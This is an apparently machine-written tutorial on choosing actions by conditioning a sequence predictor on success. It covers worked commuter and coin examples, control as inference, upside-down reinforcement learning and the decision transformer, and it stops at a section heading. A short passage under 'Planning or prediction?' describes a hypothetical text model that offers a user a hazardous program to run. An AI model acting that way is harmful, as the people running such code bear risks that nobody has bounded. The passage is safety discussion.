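# Planning by Conditioning a Sequence Predictor on a Desired Outcome

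## What does it mean to plan by conditioning a predictor on an outcome?

Planning by conditioning chooses actions using a model trained only to predict what comes next in records of past behaviour. A user adds the condition that the episode ended well, then carries out the actions the model predicts under that condition. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, summarizes the method as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed."

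This method is widely used under several names. Developers of language models sample many answers, keep the good ones and train the model to imitate them, which Russo treats as the same idea. Decision transformers, networks that take a requested score as part of their input, are another example. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) similarly gives a desired score to a network that generates whole plans. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) write that a model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess, provided someone makes the predicted moves on the board. They add that in most cases a model that predicts a capable expert does not make a comparably capable player, and much of the subject consists of working out why.

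### The basic terms

A sequence predictor is a model that takes the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability for each possible next item. Language models, for example, predict tokens (words or pieces of words). The items don't have to be text. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) consider sequences in which an expert's actions alternate with observations, such as the record of a driver steering a vehicle. A predictor that has learned from enough of these records can predict what the driver will see and do next.

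The vocabulary for such records comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines a state as a complete description of the world at some moment and an observation as a partial one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a random policy gives a probability for each action in each state. A reward is a number that measures how good the current situation is. A trajectory is the record of one episode, with its states or observations, actions and rewards in order, and its return is the sum of those rewards. Often only success or failure counts, and the return is then 1 or 0.

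The data policy, written π₀, is the policy that produced the training trajectories, or the mixture of policies if many people or programs produced them. Its support is the set of behaviours to which it gives nonzero probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a town has records of how its commuters got to work. Of these commuters, 60% took the highway, and half of them arrived on time. The other 40% took the back road, and 90% of them arrived on time. There is only one decision to make, so a trajectory is just a road followed by "on time" or "late". For every hundred commuters the records look like this:

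| | On time | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Back road | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Both | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Given no other information, a predictor that has learned these records assigns probability 0.60 to the highway and 0.40 to the back road. This distribution is the data policy. Conditioning means restricting a probability distribution to the cases in which a stated event holds, so conditioning on arriving on time removes the 34 late commuters. Of the 66 who remain, 36 took the back road, so its conditional probability is 36/66, or about 0.545.

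Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

P(back road | on time) = P(back road) × P(on time | back road) / P(on time) = 0.40 × 0.90 / 0.66 = 0.545

The vertical bar means "given that". The rule multiplies each action's old probability by that action's success rate divided by the average success rate. For the back road, this ratio is 0.90/0.66, or about 1.36, so its probability grows by that factor. For the highway, it is 0.50/0.66, or about 0.76, so its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.455. The same rule works when the outcome is a numerical return instead of a yes or no. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives that version, in which an action's weight depends on how much more likely the requested return is after that action.

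Suppose a new commuter acts on the forecast, taking the back road with probability 0.545 and the highway otherwise. The chance of arriving on time is 0.545 × 0.90 + 0.455 × 0.50 = 0.718, compared with 0.66 for past commuters. Acting on the forecast is therefore a better policy than the one in the records, even though the forecast only describes, accurately, what punctual commuters did. This is the success-conditioned policy, written π₊. In each state, it takes each action as often as the data policy took it there in episodes that ended in success.

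π₊ is still a fairly poor policy. The table shows that a commuter who took the back road every day would arrive on time 90% of the time, and π₊ closes only about a quarter of the gap between 0.66 and 0.90. The forecast favours the back road but still gives the highway some probability, because many punctual commuters took the highway and an accurate forecast has to include them.

Taking the most probable action instead of drawing one at random fixes the problem in this example, but only because the back road was already fairly popular. If 20% of commuters had used it instead of 40%, its probability given punctuality would be 0.18/0.58, or 0.31, and the most probable road for a punctual commuter would be the highway. At these success rates, the back road is the more probable road for a punctual commuter only if more than about 36% of past commuters used it.

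Conditioning also shifts the policy less toward the better action when the actions are closer in quality. Russo gives an example with two slot machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, where the data policy pulled both equally often. Conditioning on success raises the probability of choosing the better arm from 0.5 to 0.505. The overall success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better arm.

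Exact conditioning cannot add actions to a distribution's support, the set of actions with nonzero probability. If nobody in the records ever cycled to work, cycling has probability zero both before and after conditioning, however good an option it is. A trained network only approximates its data, so it may give some small probability to actions that never appear there. In the commuter example, the shift from π₀ to π₊ has a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, of 0.06 bits, compared with 1.32 bits for a shift to taking the back road every time.

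### From one decision to many

Most episodes have more than one step, so the predictor runs in a loop. The user fixes the outcome in advance, which in Douglas and colleagues' set-up means setting the first item of the sequence to a value that marks success. The predictor returns probabilities for the first action, and a program samples an action from them and carries it out. The program then adds the action and the environment's response to the sequence and queries the predictor again, with the success marker still at the front.

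The same setup applies to text generation. Russo treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, and success might be a correct final answer or a good rating from a human reader. The environment only appends the token to the text.

The goal enters the loop as a condition on a probability distribution. This is an unusual way to represent a goal, but it has precedents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a view from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent is an active predictor and its goal is a probability distribution. Control as inference, the theory behind much of the work on conditioning, takes a similar approach by adding a yes/no "optimality variable" and conditioning on "yes".

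It is less clear which part of the system should be called the agent. The predictor only returns probabilities, and the program around it acts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes building safe systems with a similar division, in which explicit, audited code controls actions and the predictor is indifferent to the consequences of its answers. Planning by conditioning separates the two roles much less, because the surrounding code carries out whatever the predictor returns, and every judgement about what to do comes from the prediction.

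### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A success-conditioned predictor estimates only what successful agents did in the recorded data, not what will happen if a particular agent takes a particular action. Choosing an action in order to succeed requires estimating that effect for each available action and comparing the results. Reinforcement learning is the study of this kind of choice, and OpenAI describes the field's central problem as selecting the policy with the highest expected return.

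In the commuter example, the answers differ in strength but point the same way. A small change to the story can make them point in opposite directions without changing any number in the records. Suppose the back road crosses a bridge that is open on 40% of days. Local commuters hear on the radio whether the bridge is open, and they take the back road whenever it is and the highway whenever it isn't. The records don't include the radio reports or the bridge's status, so they still show 40% of commuters on the back road and 90% of those on time.

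A newcomer with no radio now has to pick a road. The bridge on the back road is open on 40% of days. On those days the newcomer arrives on time nine times in ten, and on other days is always late, so the back road gives a 0.36 chance of arriving on time. The highway gives a 0.50 chance, if it is equally busy on all days.

| | No hidden information | Bridge and radio |
|---|---|---|
| What did successful commuters do? | 54.5% took the back road | 54.5% took the back road |
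| What will happen if the newcomer takes the back road? | On time 90% of the time | On time 36% of the time |
| What should the newcomer do? | Take the back road | Take the highway |

The predictor's forecast about punctual locals is exactly right in both columns. But a newcomer who acts on the forecast in the second column is punctual 42% of the time, which is worse than taking the highway every day and far worse than the locals' 66%.

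Ortega and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the difference between observing an action and performing one. Someone who sees a local take the back road learns something about the bridge, because the local knew about it, but nobody learns anything about the bridge from the newcomer taking that road. They conclude that a predictor of expert behaviour is not, in general, a sound way to choose actions. It can be under further assumptions, for instance that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the task and that the expert's policy stays fixed.

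A tempting shortcut is to reverse the conditional probability. A driver can find how often commuters on the back road were punctual (90%), rather than how often punctual commuters took the back road (54.5%), do the same for the highway, and take the road with the higher figure. This is close to evidential decision theory, the theory that an agent should choose the action that would be the best news. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that the estimate requires no knowledge of cause and effect, only records of what similar agents facing the same decision observed, what they chose and how it turned out.

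The shortcut corrects the original example's bias toward timid choices, since it always picks the back road. But it doesn't help the newcomer unless we consider carefully what counts as "similar". The locals had heard the radio and the newcomer has not, so they faced different decisions, and records that leave out the radio don't show this.

Douglas and colleagues point out another problem besides hidden information, which arises when a plan takes several steps. The predictor's rating of an opening move depends on how the agents in the data tended to follow it up. If most of them followed it up badly, the move gets a low rating, even for an agent that would follow it up well. They warn that, because of both problems, conditioning on a goal does not necessarily produce the policy most likely to reach it.

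### Planning or prediction?

Conditioning on success may carry the dangers of strong optimization if it is a form of planning. A system that selects hard enough for a measure of success ends up with extreme or harmful ways of scoring well. If conditioning is only prediction, it may be limited to what its training data contain, which would make it safer but less useful.

The worry does not depend on the model wanting anything. *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical text model that offers a user a program to run, supposedly as a better way to get more paperclips. Running the program would be hazardous because the limits on what it might do are unclear. The essay explains the model's suggestion without assuming an ulterior motive or a master plan. To produce the program, the model only had to use the fact that current machine learning models can write simple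 code to carry out ideas from a list.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that careful conditioning could put large language models to powerful and safe use, but lists problems that it calls potentially fatal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that a system that only predicts can still change the world, because people act on its answers. A prediction can even change the probability of the event it predicts. If several different predictions would each come true once people heard them, accuracy alone does not determine which one the predictor gives.

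## When is choosing well the same as Bayesian inference?

Control as inference chooses actions by defining an imaginary event that becomes more likely as reward rises, assuming that the event happened, and using Bayes' rule to infer which actions probably came before it. In a deterministic environment, this approximates the best plan to any required accuracy. In a stochastic environment, where the same action can lead to different results, the plain version can favour the worse of two actions. Corrections to the method change either the event or the kind of inference.

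### Where the idea came from

Inference usually estimates the hidden state of the world from observations, as when a robot works out its position from its sensors. Toussaint explains in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* that the same methods, applied to action selection, compute a probability distribution over actions.

*Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) gave an early version of the link. Dayan and Hinton studied a learning rule that Hinton proposed in 1989 and showed that, under certain conditions, it is sure to raise the average return, even when it changes the policy a lot in one step. They proved this by mapping the rule onto expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that alternates between inferring hidden quantities and refitting a model to them.

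Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities and computed their distribution given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that this method requires choosing the number of steps arbitrarily, and that the most probable sequence of actions need not have the highest expected reward.

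Their own method treats reward as a yes/no event whose probability equals the size of the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also treats the length of the episode as unknown, with each length γ times as probable as the length one step shorter. The probability of seeing the reward is then (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return, with γ as the discount factor. The policy that makes the reward most probable therefore also has the highest expected return, whether or not the environment is random.

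Toussaint and Storkey use EM to find that policy. The inference step computes how probable each action was, given that the reward arrived, and the usual refitting step adopts those probabilities as the new policy. This is the success-conditioned policy from the commuter example, with "the reward arrived" in place of "on time", so conditioning on success is one round of an algorithm that needs many. Toussaint and Storkey preferred a refitting step that picks the action with the highest expected return, which makes their algorithm equivalent to policy iteration, a standard planning method. On a maze of 100 by 100 squares, it found the same policies as the standard methods in the states the agent was likely to visit, with less computation. They caution against reading much into the reduction in computation, since the standard methods could probably use the same shortcut.

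Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen worked on a different branch of the idea, which treats the exponential of the reward as a probability. Botvinick and Toussaint presented planning as inference to cognitive scientists in 2012. Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses the exponential form and is the usual starting point today.

### The optimality variable

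Levine gives every step of an episode an extra yes/no variable O, the optimality variable, and defines its probability by the reward r for taking action a in state s:

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / α)

The number α is the temperature. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards in the formula must be zero or negative. Levine points out that subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward meets this requirement without changing the result.

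Before any conditioning, the probability of a trajectory τ is a product of action probabilities, which come from the data policy π₀, and transition probabilities, which come from the environment:

P₀(τ) = P(s₁) × π₀(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π₀(a₂ | s₂) × …

Conditioning on O = 1 at every step multiplies this by exp(r/α) once for each step. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the individual rewards combine into the return R(τ):

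P(τ | O = 1 at every step) = P₀(τ) × exp(R(τ) / α) / Z

Z is the sum of P₀(τ) × exp(R(τ)/α) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. Levine assumes that π₀ chooses uniformly among the actions, and notes that this loses no generality because the reward can absorb any other prior.

Suppose a contestant opens one of two doors and then one of two boxes behind it. One box behind the left door holds two coins and the other is empty. Each box behind the right door holds one coin. The contents never change, and under the prior the contestant chooses both the door and the box at random.

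| Box | Coins | Prior | Temperature 4 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door, first box | 2 | 0.25 | 0.316 | 0.534 | 0.964 |
| Left door, second box | 0 | 0.25 | 0.192 | 0.072 | 0.0003 |
| Right door, first box | 1 | 0.25 | 0.246 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| Right door, second box | 1 | 0.25 | 0.246 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| Average coins | | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.96 |

At a high temperature, the posterior (the distribution after conditioning) is almost the same as the prior. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the best box, until that box has nearly all of it.

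### Working backwards from the end

Levine computes the posterior policy without listing every trajectory, which would be infeasible in a long episode. He uses "backward messages", written β. The message β(s, a) is the probability that O = 1 at every step from now to the end, given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The message β(s) is the same probability before the agent has picked an action.

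At the last step, β(s, a) is just exp(r(s, a)/α). Two rules then carry the messages back to the beginning, where s′ is the next state:

β(s) = Σₐ π₀(a | s) × β(s, a)

β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / α) × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × β(s′)

Bayes' rule turns the messages into a policy:

P(a | s, O = 1 from now on) = π₀(a | s) × β(s, a) / β(s)

This is the commuter formula with messages in place of success rates. If we leave out the constant that keeps probabilities below 1, the left door's message in the coin game at temperature 1 is the average of e² and e⁰, or 4.19, and the right door's is e, or 2.72. The contestant should therefore open the left door with probability 4.19/(4.19 + 2.72) = 0.607, and then the two-coin box with probability 0.881. The product is 0.534, as in the table.

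Taking logarithms shows the connection with ordinary planning. Write Q(s, a) for α log β(s, a) and V(s) for α log β(s). Without chance, the two rules become:

V(s) = α log Σₐ π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Together they form the soft Bellman equation. Most planning algorithms are based on the ordinary Bellman equation, which has the same second line but defines V(s) as the largest available Q(s, a). The soft version replaces that maximum with a value between the average and the maximum. The left door in the coin game is worth 1.43 at temperature 1 and 1.83 at temperature 0.25, and its value approaches 2 as the temperature falls towards zero.

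The prior's influence on which action is chosen also fades in this limit. An action's prior probability enters V as α log π₀(a | s), so an action that the data policy takes one time in a thousand incurs a penalty of 6.9 units of reward at temperature 1 but only 0.07 at temperature 0.01. Low-temperature inference can therefore settle on a rare action because it is better, provided the data policy gives it nonzero probability. Plain conditioning on success could not do this in the commuter example.

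### Tilting as a trade between reward and divergence

Tilting also solves an optimization problem. Suppose a planner may choose any distribution q over trajectories and wants a high expected return, but pays a penalty of α for each nat of KL divergence from the prior. (A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit, about 1.44 bits.) The planner maximises:

J(q) = E_q[R] − α KL(q ‖ P₀)

Write P* for the tilted distribution P₀ × exp(R/α) / Z. Taking logarithms of that definition and rearranging gives the return of any trajectory in terms of the two distributions:

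R(τ) = α log(P*(τ) / P₀(τ)) + α log Z

The KL divergence of q from P₀ is the average of log(q/P₀) under q. Putting both expressions into J makes the P₀ terms cancel:

J(q) = α E_q[log(P*/P₀) − log(q/P₀)] + α log Z = α log Z − α KL(q ‖ P*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same, so J is largest only when q = P*. Conditioning on the optimality variable and maximising reward with a KL penalty therefore give the same distribution. In the coin game at temperature 1, the average reward under the tilted distribution is 1.46 coins and the divergence is 0.22 nats. The difference, 1.24, equals log Z.

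With a uniform prior and episodes of fixed length, the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness (entropy), so this kind of planning is also called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. KL-penalised training uses the same trade-off, with a language model as the prior.

### What chance changes

The proof lets q be any distribution over trajectories, but an agent can only choose its actions. This restriction makes no difference in a deterministic environment, because once the starting state is fixed, the actions determine the rest of the trajectory. Any reweighting of the possible trajectories is therefore also a reweighting of action sequences, and some policy produces it exactly. If success is all or nothing, a success-conditioned policy in such an environment always succeeds, since every trajectory in its posterior is a success and no chance event can divert the agent from the one it is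 following. The punctual commuters' policy could fail only because traffic involved luck.

In a stochastic environment, conditioning on the desired outcome changes the probabilities of both the agent's actions and random events in the environment. Levine describes the result as a planner that assumes it has some control over the dynamics, with a penalty that depends on how much the assumed dynamics differ from the true ones.

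Consider a choice between a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average payoff is 0.75, so the safe action is better. With a uniform prior and temperature 1, the messages are:

Safe: e¹ = 2.72

Gamble: 0.25 × e³ + 0.75 × e⁰ = 5.77

The posterior gives the gamble a probability of 5.77/8.49 = 0.68. It also raises the probability of winning after gambling from 0.25 to 0.87. The average return under this posterior is 2.09, but an agent that gambles with probability 0.68 earns only 0.83 on average, less than the 0.875 it would earn by tossing a coin to choose.

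The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation conditions on an invented event that isn't what the agent wants. Subtracting the largest payoff, 3, from every reward shows what that event is. A win counts as "optimal" with probability 1, the safe payoff with probability 0.135 and a loss with probability 0.05. The gamble therefore counts as "optimal" 29% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the safe payoff.

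The soft Bellman equation shows the same problem. With chance, its second line becomes:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log E[exp(V(s′) / α)]

The exponential inside the average lets one very good outcome outweigh many bad ones, and Levine warns that this makes the policy risk-seeking. Lowering the temperature perfected the plan in the coin game, but here it makes the risk-seeking worse.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

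Levine's remedy is to take luck out of the planner's hands. He restricts q to distributions that use the environment's true transition probabilities and leaves only the policy free. The transitions then cancel out of the KL divergence, and the second line of the soft Bellman equation contains an ordinary average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

This is a form of variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to compute or use with the closest one from a restricted family. The earlier proof still applies, so J(q) equals α log Z minus α times the divergence of q from the exact posterior, and the closest q is the one with the highest J. In the safe-or-gamble choice, log Z is 1.45 and the best achievable J is 0.88.

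The gamble now has weight exp(0.75) = 2.12 against 2.72 for the safe action, which gives it a probability of 0.44. The two versions move in opposite directions as the temperature falls:

| Temperature | Gamble, exact posterior | Gamble, dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.27 |

The approximation is needed here because exact inference solves the wrong problem. Levine concedes that this correction is a bit unsatisfying, since the appeal of the approach was that a planner could just write down a model, condition on success and run standard inference.

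Another solution is to condition on a different event. If the chance of "yes" is proportional to the reward, as in Toussaint and Storkey's method, the gamble scores 0.25 and the safe action 0.33. The gamble's posterior probability is then 0.43, so exact inference correctly ranks the safe action higher.

Other definitions of optimality do worse. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, observe that several planning algorithms differ only in how they define the probability of optimality. The cross-entropy method, for example, counts a trajectory as optimal if its return exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the posterior puts all its probability on the gamble, and with a threshold of 0.5, it puts 20% there. Networks that choose actions given a requested return face much the same problem when the data contain lucky episodes.

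### Which kind of inference is planning?

"Inference" covers several different calculations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares those researchers have used for planning and concludes that none is quite right when the environment involves chance.

They write every kind of inference as a search for a distribution that scores well on two counts. It should fit the dynamics and the rewards, and it earns credit for entropy. Only the entropy term differs:

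| Type of inference | What it computes | Entropy it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A sum over all trajectories | Actions and outcomes |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable trajectory | None |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed list of actions, averaging over luck | Everything except the entropy of that list |
| Planning | The best policy | Outcomes only, given states and actions |

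On this account, a planner should consider every way chance events could turn out but gets no credit for acting at random. In deterministic environments, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference give the same value for the best plan. Their values differ when chance affects the outcome. Marginal MAP is the best of the established methods, but it fixes every action in advance, so its plans can't react to events. It is also very hard to compute, even for simple problems.

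Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on 5,000 small artificial problems with varying amounts of randomness. When randomness was high, their approximate planning inference beat all the other types of inference, including exact versions. When it was low, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than their approximation. In another test, the agent could give up some reward to make quick reactions less necessary. Their method chose not to and earned the full reward of 1, while a strong marginal MAP planner did so and earned 0.33.

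Planning inference was also tested on six benchmark domains from a 2011 planning competition. It was only competitive with the best existing methods in the four domains that were nearly deterministic, but had a clear advantage in the other two. The evidence fits the theory, although none of the competition domains had as much randomness as the artificial problems where the method did best.

Planning inference can still favour the gamble. It scores a policy by (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where λ is a risk parameter that plays the role of 1/α. At λ = 1 the gamble scores higher than the safe action, 1.75 to 1. The safe action scores higher only when λ is below about 0.26, and the usual goal of maximising expected return corresponds to λ approaching zero. With the optimality variable, a single number, the temperature, sets both the agent's attitude to risk and the randomness of its policy. Lázaro-Gredilla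 and colleagues show that the two can be chosen separately.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) applies inference to whole policies instead of trajectories. It weights each deterministic policy by the exponential of its expected return, and the agent draws a policy at random according to these weights. The method averages over luck before taking the exponential, so the gamble again gets probability 0.44. Tolpin compares the approaches using two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0. If the actions succeed 90% and 50% of the time, the optimality variable gives the better one probability 0.578, while Tolpin's method and entropy-regularised planning both give it 0.599. When all rewards for success are the same size, the optimality variable weakens the preference for the better action but does not reverse it.

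Tolpin's method and entropy-regularised planning differ when an agent can return to the same state. In one of his examples, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and usually leads back to the same choice. His method picks a policy once and keeps to it, so it gives the rewarded action a probability of 0.73 however likely the return is. An entropy-regularised agent chooses again at every visit and receives a bonus for randomness each time. If the unrewarded action leads back 90% of the time, that agent takes the rewarded action on only 22% of visits. It still collects the reward in about 74% of episodes, so the delay loses little reward here, but the two methods have different objectives.

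### An environment the agent does not know

All these methods assume that the planner knows the probabilities. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that this assumption leaves out the central difficulty of reinforcement learning. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to consider what it would learn from its actions, and the optimality variable doesn't account for that.

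In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1. A second gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. Many other actions give slightly less than 1. If the agent has more than a few episodes, it should try the unknown action once, then either keep it or switch to the one that gives 1. In the worst case, it loses 3 units of reward compared with always taking the best action, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case loss.

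An agent using control as inference chooses actions according to their expected rewards. If the unknown action is equally likely to give +2 or −2, its expected reward is 0, which is lower than that of every other action. With 100 actions, a temperature of 1 and distractors that each give a reward of 0.9, the agent tries the unknown action about once in 245 episodes. Lowering the temperature makes it try the action even less often.

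O'Donoghue and colleagues add that the framework's terminology obscures the problem. The "posterior probability of optimality" is generally not the agent's confidence that an action is best, although the name suggests it is. In the safe-or-gamble choice, this posterior is 0.68 for an action that cannot be the best under the planner's own model.

Thompson sampling, an older method, does use that confidence. It draws one possible environment at random, weighted by the current probabilities, and takes the best action for that environment. In the example, it therefore has an even chance of trying the unknown action in the first episode, and its expected loss is 2.

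O'Donoghue and colleagues favour a small change to control as inference that makes it equivalent to K-learning, an algorithm O'Donoghue published in 2018. K-learning scores an uncertain action by a soft maximum over the possible values of its average reward. At temperature 0.25, the unknown action scores 1.83 instead of 0, more than any familiar action. The same optimism spoiled the safe-or-gamble choice, but here it concerns an unknown average reward that a single trial would reveal. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the modified method performs well. They also acknowledge that the original framework has produced good algorithms for problems where exploration is not the main difficulty.

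Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, also treats planning as inference but builds curiosity into the objective. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), agents choose actions that maximise expected information gain within constraints set by their preferences. The paper adds a backward pass from the goal that rules out actions that would make the goal unreachable. The agent then uses the usual inference to choose among the rest.

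## How is a network trained to act on a requested return?

A network learns to act on a requested return through supervised learning, which fits a network to examples with known answers. Each step of a recorded episode supplies an example. The input is the state and the reward collected over the rest of the episode, and the answer is the action the agent took. After training, a user replaces the collected reward with a desired one, and the network outputs the actions that were followed by that much reward in its training data.

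The two best-known versions are upside-down reinforcement learning, in which the agent gathers its own data, and the decision transformer, which learns from a fixed dataset. Both matched or beat standard methods on some tasks when they appeared. But in later comparisons on several robot benchmarks, imitating only the best episodes works about as well.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning methods predict reward from states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making reward an input and the action an output. The agent receives a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm.

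The network approximates what they call a behaviour function:

B(a, s, d, h) = P(action = a | state = s, return over the next h steps = d)

Here d is the desired return and h is the desired horizon, the number of steps in which to collect it. This is the success-conditioned policy π₊, where success means collecting d in h steps. In a small environment, we can estimate it by counting. We take all recorded stretches that start in s, last h steps and earn d, and find the fraction that began with action a.

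Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a toy environment. In the starting state, the agent can take action A or B. A gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state, where the only action, C, gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 step | A |
| Start | 1 | 1 step | B |
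| Start | 1 | 2 steps | A |
| Second state | −1 | 1 step | C |

A request for a return of 1 leads to different actions depending on the horizon. The table has no row for a return of 3 because that return never occurs in the data. In larger environments, most combinations of state, return and horizon never occur in the data, so a network has to replace the table.

The training examples are past episodes, relabelled with the returns they achieved. An episode in which the agent was told to earn 200 but earned 50 is still a good example of how to earn 50. Schmidhuber points out that any stretch of an episode can be relabelled this way, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

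The full algorithm is a loop:

1. Play a few episodes with random actions and store them in a buffer.
2. Train the network on stretches from the buffer, each labelled with the return and horizon it actually had.
3. Choose new commands that ask for a little more than the best episodes so far.
4. Play new episodes under those commands and add them to the buffer, which keeps only the highest-scoring episodes.
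5. Go back to step 2.

In step 3, Srivastava and colleagues take the best episodes in the buffer and compute the mean and standard deviation of their returns. They draw the desired return at random between the mean and one standard deviation above it, and set the horizon to the episodes' average length. If the best episodes had a mean return of 150 and a standard deviation of 20, the desired return would fall between 150 and 170.

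The training objective does not favour high returns; it only fits the network to the actions in the buffer. The method pushes towards higher scores through which episodes it keeps and what it requests. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that it does not formally maximise expected return. They also quote what Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich wrote in 2004 about turning reinforcement learning completely into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this." The loop is also not guaranteed to settle on a good policy, a problem that *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines.

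After each step of an episode, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return and shortens the horizon by one. Without this update, the network would receive combinations of state and command unlike those in its training data. For example, if every step gives a reward of 1, the training data pairs states near the end of an episode only with small remaining returns, but an unchanged command would pair them with a large one. Srivastava and colleagues find this mismatch in reward-conditioned policies, a similar method that fixes its target at the start of the episode. When rewards are negative, subtracting them raises the desired return, possibly beyond anything achievable, so Srivastava and colleagues cap it at an estimate of the maximum return.

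Another difficulty was getting the network to use the command. Early in training, when episodes are much alike, a network can predict actions fairly well from the state alone. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they placed the command beside the state in the input. They instead used an architecture in which the command multiplies the features that the network computes from the state, or sets some of the network's weights, which makes the command harder to ignore.

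The algorithm was tested on four simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each. Among the standard methods used for comparison, DQN learns the value of each action, and the others adjust a policy in small steps to increase return.

| Task | What the agent must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on a pad | Solved, with an average return over 200; similar to DQN and behind A2C |
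| TakeCover | Dodge fireballs, using images | Well ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer | Propel a three-link robot through fluid | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | Balance a two-part pole on a cart | Much slower than the others; most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, but some failed |

These tasks were already easy in 2019, and Srivastava and colleagues chose them for comparison. Upside-down reinforcement learning stood out more when they withheld all reward until the last step of each episode. The standard methods became unstable or very slow, or failed completely, although a carefully tuned version of A2C still landed the spacecraft. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance and improved on the double pendulum. Its training labels contain only total rewards, so the timing of the reward matters little.

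Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether trained agents followed commands or had learned one good policy. For one LunarLander agent, the correlation between the requested and the obtained return was about 0.98. But two agents trained on the delayed-reward version with different random seeds behaved differently. One followed its commands closely, while the other obtained a return above 200 for nearly every request.

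### The decision transformer

Offline reinforcement learning looks for a good policy in a fixed dataset, without trying anything out in the environment. The usual approach, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, is to learn the values of actions, use them to improve the policy, and guard against actions that the data don't support. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, replaced all this with next-token prediction. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on trajectories written in this order:

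R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. The return-to-go and the state for each step come before the action aₜ in the sequence because this kind of transformer predicts each item only from earlier items. The ordinary reward for an action would not work in place of the return-to-go, since it comes after the action and describes only the past.

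The training loss covers the actions alone. For discrete actions, such as the buttons in a video game, it is the cross-entropy:

Loss = −average of log P(aₜ | R̂ₜ, sₜ and the preceding steps)

For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, Chen and colleagues use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions as the training loss. This changes what the network learns. Schmidhuber gives the example of two equally long paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. A network that outputs probabilities learns to go left half the time, but one that minimises squared error on a steering angle would learn the average of left and right, which leads straight into the obstacle.

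The user sets the first return-to-go at the start of an episode. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Chen and colleagues set it to 3,600. If the first action earned a reward of 3, the program would append a return-to-go of 3,597 and the new state to the sequence, and the network would predict the second action. These steps repeat until the episode ends. Chen and colleagues mostly based the initial targets on expert scores, but in two Atari games they requested about five times the highest return in the data. No training example has a return that high, so the network has to extrapolate.

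#### Shortest paths from random walks

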